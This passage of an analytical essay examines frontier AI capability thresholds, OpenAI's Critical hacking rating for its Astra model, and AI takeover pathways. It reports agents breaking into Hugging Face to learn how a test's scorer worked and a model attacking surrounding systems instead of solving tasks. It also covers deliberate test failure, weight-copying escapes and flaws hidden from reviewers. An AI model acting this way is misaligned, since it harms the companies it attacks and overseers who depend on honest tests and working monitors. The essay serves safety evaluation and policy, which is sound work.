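These marks have a clear source, which makes them better than arbitrary numbers. But reaching them shows that a model knows more than most experts, while the threshold is about whether a novice could use that knowledge. A novice with an excellent adviser might still contaminate every sample. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

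Scoring rules can also decide the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 percent on a 60-question test of practical knowledge, well below the 80 percent mark, but it had refused to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. This rule is cautious, since a model that refuses may well know the answer, but it means that the model passed the mark only on the assumption that it could have answered the questions it refused.

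OpenAI says it was difficult to choose score thresholds for its three newest tests for the Critical level in biology. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one test it also used a statistical baseline. GPT-6 Astra scored below all of these thresholds.

OpenAI's cutoff scores for self-improvement have the weakest connection to their threshold. In one test, models try to find bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra solved 78 percent of the 41 problems, which was below the cutoff for High. OpenAI says it uses the test because bugs waste computing power and slow research, but it does not explain how well a model would have to debug to help every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. To find out, it could give some research teams the model and others a human assistant, and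 compare how much they got done.

OpenAI's threat modelling for the card follows the same pattern. For biology, OpenAI developed detailed scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to prepare for the Critical level. For hacking, its scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a break-in to the international financial system. It also considers cyberattacks that the model might start by itself. All of these scenarios could be catastrophic, but none goes as far as an AI system gaining lasting control.

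### The case for flexible thresholds

Until 2024, Anthropic specified more of its tests in advance. It then began requiring a written case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic said that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that the most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one beforehand was impractical.

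Experience supports this. Anthropic's original policy required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with six times as much effective computing power could reach a threshold. The company later admitted that some of its evaluations had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. METR's one-hour bound was out of date within two years. OpenAI has retired both of the automated tests it used for the High level of hacking capability, because models had saturated them. A company that had permanently tied its decisions to any of these numbers would now be relying on a test that no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones.

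Written arguments can also include information that a score leaves out. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must set out the threat models, the evidence about each relevant model, the safeguards and how well they work, and whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold. To write such a report, a company has to connect its tests to the harms they are meant to assess. Readers can then challenge particular steps in the argument, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey.

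A company that decides what counts as evidence after seeing the results can usually find a reason to continue. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it would prefer third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

Anthropic's rules require an outside review only if a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the research threshold. If the company concludes that a model is not past the threshold, the rules therefore don't require anyone outside to check that conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases, and METR has already reviewed reports when the rules did not require it.

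A company could fix the capability level and the reason for it in advance but leave the choice of test open. This would keep much of the flexibility and remove some of the danger. If the company replaced a saturated test, it would have to explain why the new one measured the same level. In its changelog, Anthropic already does something similar for the wording of its thresholds.

### August 2026

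The first big test of such a threshold came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert advice. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent for signs of misalignment.

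Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing down one of its own models because of hacking concerns. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, concluded by 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later. The release came 27 days after the first announcement.

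OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI paused much of the work but continued some of it on a smaller scale under stricter controls. That is consistent with the rule if those controls counted as the missing standard. Compliance is harder to judge because the standard didn't exist before the model, and OpenAI was writing it and applying it at the same time.

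The evidence for the Critical rating was strong but did not match the definition word for word. In the most important tests, OpenAI's experts supervised the model without giving it any ideas. Working with up to 64 helper agents, it found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and took control of the computer running it. The model took 29 hours to succeed against a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. It also broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In Irregular's tests, however, it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

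The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI gave the model the higher rating, even though a company that wanted to avoid it could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not "many". Vague wording can therefore lead to a more cautious rating, but only if the company chooses one.

Once OpenAI had accepted that the model was capable enough, it had to justify the release on other grounds. Some of its safeguards were against human attackers, and it relied on alignment and monitoring to address attacks that the model might start itself. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This is a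 large improvement, but OpenAI cautions that passing such tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

Monitoring is an expensive second line of defence. OpenAI estimated that it added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The fastest attacks in Astra's evaluations took several hours, so this response could be quick enough if the monitor detects the attack soon after it starts.

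Other companies did not follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic as saying that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies had slowed some releases, but neither was stopping.

The threshold was only one reason OpenAI slowed down. The company cited both Astra's results and the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The incident did involve copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, not Critical. A critic could argue that the agents in July had already met the Critical definition by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target. A defender of the rating could reply that Hugging Face was not hardened enough, or that the actions of about 700 agents, most of them copies of a different internal model, do not show what Sol could do.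 The definition does not settle this because it refers to what "the model" can do without specifying how many copies may work together. OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and said it would revise the framework to take more account of the environments in which its models operate.

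## Should evaluations be derived from takeover pathways?

Anthropic's move to written risk reports and OpenAI's new attention to deployment environments both make it less obvious that evaluations should start from takeover pathways. The argument that they should runs as follows:

1. When a model fails a test, the failure counts only against pathways that require the ability the model lacks.
2. If evaluators choose tests on other grounds, such as convenience, they do not know which pathways the tests leave open.
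3. A developer that cites those tests as evidence of safety therefore cannot say how much of the danger they rule out.
4. So evaluators should derive their tests from takeover pathways.

The last step is too strong. Suppose a doctor wants to rule out a thyroid problem, and a routine blood test last week measured the patient's thyroid hormones. The result is as informative as if the doctor had ordered the test for that purpose. But the doctor has to check what the test covered, and order another if it left something out.

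Evaluators can likewise work out which pathways an existing test covers. The argument therefore supports the more modest conclusion that someone should do this before a developer cites a test as evidence of safety, and that evaluators should build new tests for the pathways no existing test covers. Tests that serve other purposes, such as tracking general progress, don't need to be linked to a pathway.

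Many specialists seem to agree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 experts at a workshop broadly agreed that benchmarks need to be tailored to specific risk scenarios. However, the paper mainly covers criminal hacking and weapons, and only part of loss of control.

### The gap between tests and real use

The argument assumes that a failed test can show that a model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish what a model can do but not what it can't. It cites a test of whether models could exploit a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the flaws. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

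They considered this a bigger problem for takeover than for misuse. To judge what criminals could do with a model, evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities. A misaligned model acting for itself might use abilities that no human had drawn out.

This is a good reason to distrust a single failure, but a failure that persists when the model gets more computing power is more convincing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting how a model's score changes with the amount of computing power it may use during a test. A model that still scores zero with 100 times as much computing power probably lacks the ability or is hiding it.

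Bengio and colleagues describe a broader "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Tests often seem to overstate a model's usefulness, because real tasks are more complicated, but they can also miss dangers that appear only in use. In one study Bengio and colleagues cite, training models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

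Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to, benchmark scores leave out how people use a model, and nobody can foresee every way a model might fail. Deriving tests from pathways helps most with the first problem, because evaluators then have to specify which real activity each task stands for. This does not close the gap, because a simulated task can still be easier than the real activity.

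### Can one general measure do the job?

Deriving tests from takeover pathways takes a lot of work, which may be unnecessary if abilities rise together. A model too weak for long programming tasks would then be too weak to deceive a government, and evaluators could track a general measure such as the time horizon instead.

Scores on common benchmarks tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 19 models and five benchmarks, the figure is 90 percent. However, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites another analysis, of 60 models and 44 benchmarks, that found eight factors.

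The result depends partly on which tests researchers include. The five benchmarks behind the 90 percent figure cover academic knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. None of them involves deceiving anyone, earning money or repairing a machine.

Comparing weak models with strong ones can also make abilities look more closely linked than they are among the strongest models. Similarly, taller children are usually better readers across ages 5 to 15, but height barely predicts reading ability among ten-year-olds. Developers mostly need to judge frontier models, which are all strong.

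Even with a strong general factor, some models would be much better at a dangerous ability than their general ability suggests. If the factor explained 75 percent of the variation in the dangerous ability, and scores followed a bell curve, about one in 44 models of average general ability would score more than a standard deviation above average on the dangerous ability. If the factor explained only half the variation, about one in 13 would.

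Models' abilities are uneven. METR measured far shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks. In both cases, a software score would overstate the other ability. Understating an ability would be more dangerous. For example, a company that trained a model intensively to persuade people might make it far more persuasive than its time horizon on software tasks suggested.

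Jackson and colleagues expect related abilities to improve together, so that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If so, some takeovers are more likely than they would otherwise seem. Suppose a pathway requires four abilities and evaluators think a model has a 50 percent chance of having each one. The chance that it has all four is about 6 percent if the abilities are independent, but 50 percent if they always come together.

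A general measure is therefore useful as a first screen. A model that fails at nearly everything, as the models of 2023 did, probably can't complete any pathway, so evaluators can save their more expensive tests for stronger models, for which a general score is not enough. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that tests of dangerous capabilities matter for policy even when their results do not track general benchmark averages.

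### Takeovers that nobody has described

A real takeover might not follow any published pathway, and tests derived from those pathways could then miss it. Barnett and Thiergart raised this problem in 2024, suggesting that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts would overlook. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that the estimates from risk models may be lower bounds, because the models cover only some scenarios. A lower bound can help a company compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe.

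The Hugging Face incident supports this objection. None of the nine pathways compared earlier starts with hundreds of AI agents breaking into another company to find out how a test's scorer works. But the agents used hacking, planning and coordination, which all appear in several of those pathways. A good test of how groups of agents coordinate could have given some warning, even if its designers had a different pathway in mind.

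Evaluators should therefore prioritize abilities that many pathways require, especially planning and deception, because a pathway nobody has described will probably require them too. They can also reserve some effort for exploration without a scenario. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) calls for rapid, exploratory work of this kind before companies release their models. However, exploration is better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. Bengio and colleagues caution that the risk may still be high even if a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, finds nothing.

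Every other way of choosing tests also leaves unknown pathways untested. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a takeover, and published pathways account for 70 percent of that risk. Tests that ruled out all of those pathways would reduce the risk to 0.3 percent. Nobody knows the true share, but if a developer lists the pathways behind its tests, critics can point out what is missing without first having to guess what the tests are for.

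### Could publishing the tests help attackers?

A detailed pathway is partly a set of instructions, and the matching tests show which steps are hardest. If evaluators published realistic tasks with automatic scoring, someone could use them to train an open-weight model in exactly the abilities of concern. Publication could also help a misaligned model, because tests that ended up in its training data might be easier for it to recognise and fail on purpose.

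Barnett and Thiergart's account of misuse testing strengthens this concern, because staying ahead of attackers may require denying them some models and tools.

But some parts of the reasoning are much more sensitive than others. A developer can explain why an escaped model would need to pass identity checks, and why the test's threshold is 5 percent, without publishing the forged documents that worked. For a similar problem, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies publish summary figures, such as how much of their AI agents' activity they monitor, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. Developers could do the same with their pathways and tests.

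The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes an ideal system that would go further. Evaluators would not have direct access to a model's weights, and its developer would not know exactly which tests they ran, which would also make it harder to train the model to pass them.

The danger of misuse is thus a reason to publish selectively rather than to avoid deriving tests from takeover pathways. If evaluators keep a whole pathway secret, outsiders can't check whether the tests follow from it. For many pathways, secrecy would also achieve little, since *AI 2027* and similar scenarios already describe them publicly. It would mainly help with technical details, such as how to make a pathogen or exploit a particular software flaw.

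### After models pass the tests

However carefully evaluators derive capability tests, the tests stop providing reassurance once a model passes them. The case for safety then rests on the model's propensities and on safeguards. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, several developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

Propensity tests are not yet good enough to replace capability evaluations. Apollo Research concluded that its test results for Claude 4.6 could not be reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

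Developers also need capability tests to design their safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues treat any mismatch between safeguards and the actual capabilities or autonomy of a model in use as a hazard. Suppose a company's staff can stop a suspicious agent within 30 minutes of an alert. That is fast enough if the agent needs six hours to copy its weights out of the network, but too slow if its successor needs only 20 minutes. The company can use a capability test to find out which situation it is in.

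The pathway determines what evaluators should measure. For an escape, they need to know how quickly a model can get out, and for sabotage of safety research, how subtle a flaw it can hide from reviewers. Such tests now aim to find out what the safeguards have to withstand, rather than to show that a model can't complete a step, so a pass or fail result is not enough. Once a model has clearly passed, evaluators will usually learn more by testing the monitoring than by repeating the test.

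### Starting from the company instead of the model

Safety engineers in industries such as aviation often start by examining how people and machines control one another, because accidents can happen even when no single part has failed. Carlucci and colleagues applied this approach to an imaginary AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They based the company's safeguards on public documents, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

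One of their three methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, has four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, such as humans losing control of the company's code.
2. Map who controls what. Here, a security team and software engineers both have ways to stop the agent.
3. Ask how each control could go wrong. The security team might stop the agent too late.
4. Work out why that could happen. An alert might sit in a queue, or staff might have to wait for approval.

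For the last step, an AI model generated about 250 scenarios, and a second copy of the model grouped them into roughly 30 types (the final list has 35). In one, staff stop checking an agent's work because it has been reliable in the past. In another, an engineer shuts down the wrong agent by mistake. In a third, staff shut down the right agent, but programs it started keep running. Most of these problems concern the company rather than the model, so testing the model's abilities would not reveal them.

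Another method is to look for dangers that build up while everyone does their job normally. If a company upgrades its model overnight but keeps its monitoring tuned to the old one, its safeguards may be too weak even though nothing has broken. A slower problem arises when an agent writes more and more of the company's code and tests. Reviewers then increasingly judge its new work by the standards of its old work, including any consistent mistakes.

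The researchers also looked for gaps in the published rules. They found a named role with the authority to expand an AI system's use before a full audit, but none with matching authority to reduce it. A company might have a role with the authority to reduce use but not disclose it.

The study doesn't show that real companies have these problems, and the researchers didn't rank the scenarios by likelihood or severity. Their method for finding gradual dangers assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it is poorly suited to a deceptive AI system. The analysis covers only the company itself and doesn't follow any scenario through to a takeover.

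Hazard analysis and takeover pathways therefore work best together. In Hubinger's sabotage pathway, a model hides flaws in safety experiments. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before or alongside its code may look only for confirmation that the code does what the agent intended. Evaluators could combine these ideas by having a model hide a flaw and write a reassuring explanation, then measuring how often reviewers find the flaw with and without the explanation.

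### Estimating the probability of each step

Some safety-critical industries also calculate how likely an accident is. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this kind of calculation to AI. They choose representative scenarios, break them into steps and estimate the risk without AI. Experts then estimate how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each number. In simplified form:

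expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model doubled the number of attempts and tripled the success rate, the expected harm would rise to $120 million. A developer that knew how much added harm was acceptable could work backwards to a capability threshold, which would then have a justification that most current thresholds lack.

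Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control as well as hacking, but so far they have applied it extensively only to hacking, where researchers have catalogued attackers' steps in detail. Carlucci and colleagues, one of whom works at SaferAI, the organisation that developed the method, argue that it fails for loss of control because nobody has an established way to divide the risk into measurable steps, there is no past catastrophe on which to base the estimates, and propensity tests are too immature to supply reliable numbers.

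Uncertainties about individual steps also multiply. If a takeover pathway has four steps, and experts can say only that each has between a 1 and a 10 percent chance of success given the earlier ones, the chance of completing all four is between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. Nobody can check such an estimate against past events, as insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods.

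A rough model may still help people set priorities. Murray and colleagues note that building one can show which steps are bottlenecks and where further testing would reduce uncertainty most. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total risk but all show that one safeguard reduces it more than another, a company has a good reason to adopt that safeguard first.

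According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), some industries estimate the probability of harm, while others check that a system meets precise criteria in specified scenarios. Fixed criteria are currently more practical for AI takeover. For example, a regulator could require a company's monitoring to catch at least 99 of 100 staged attempts by an agent to copy its weights outside the company. This requirement would come from the escape pathway, and applying it wouldn't involve estimating the probability of a takeover.
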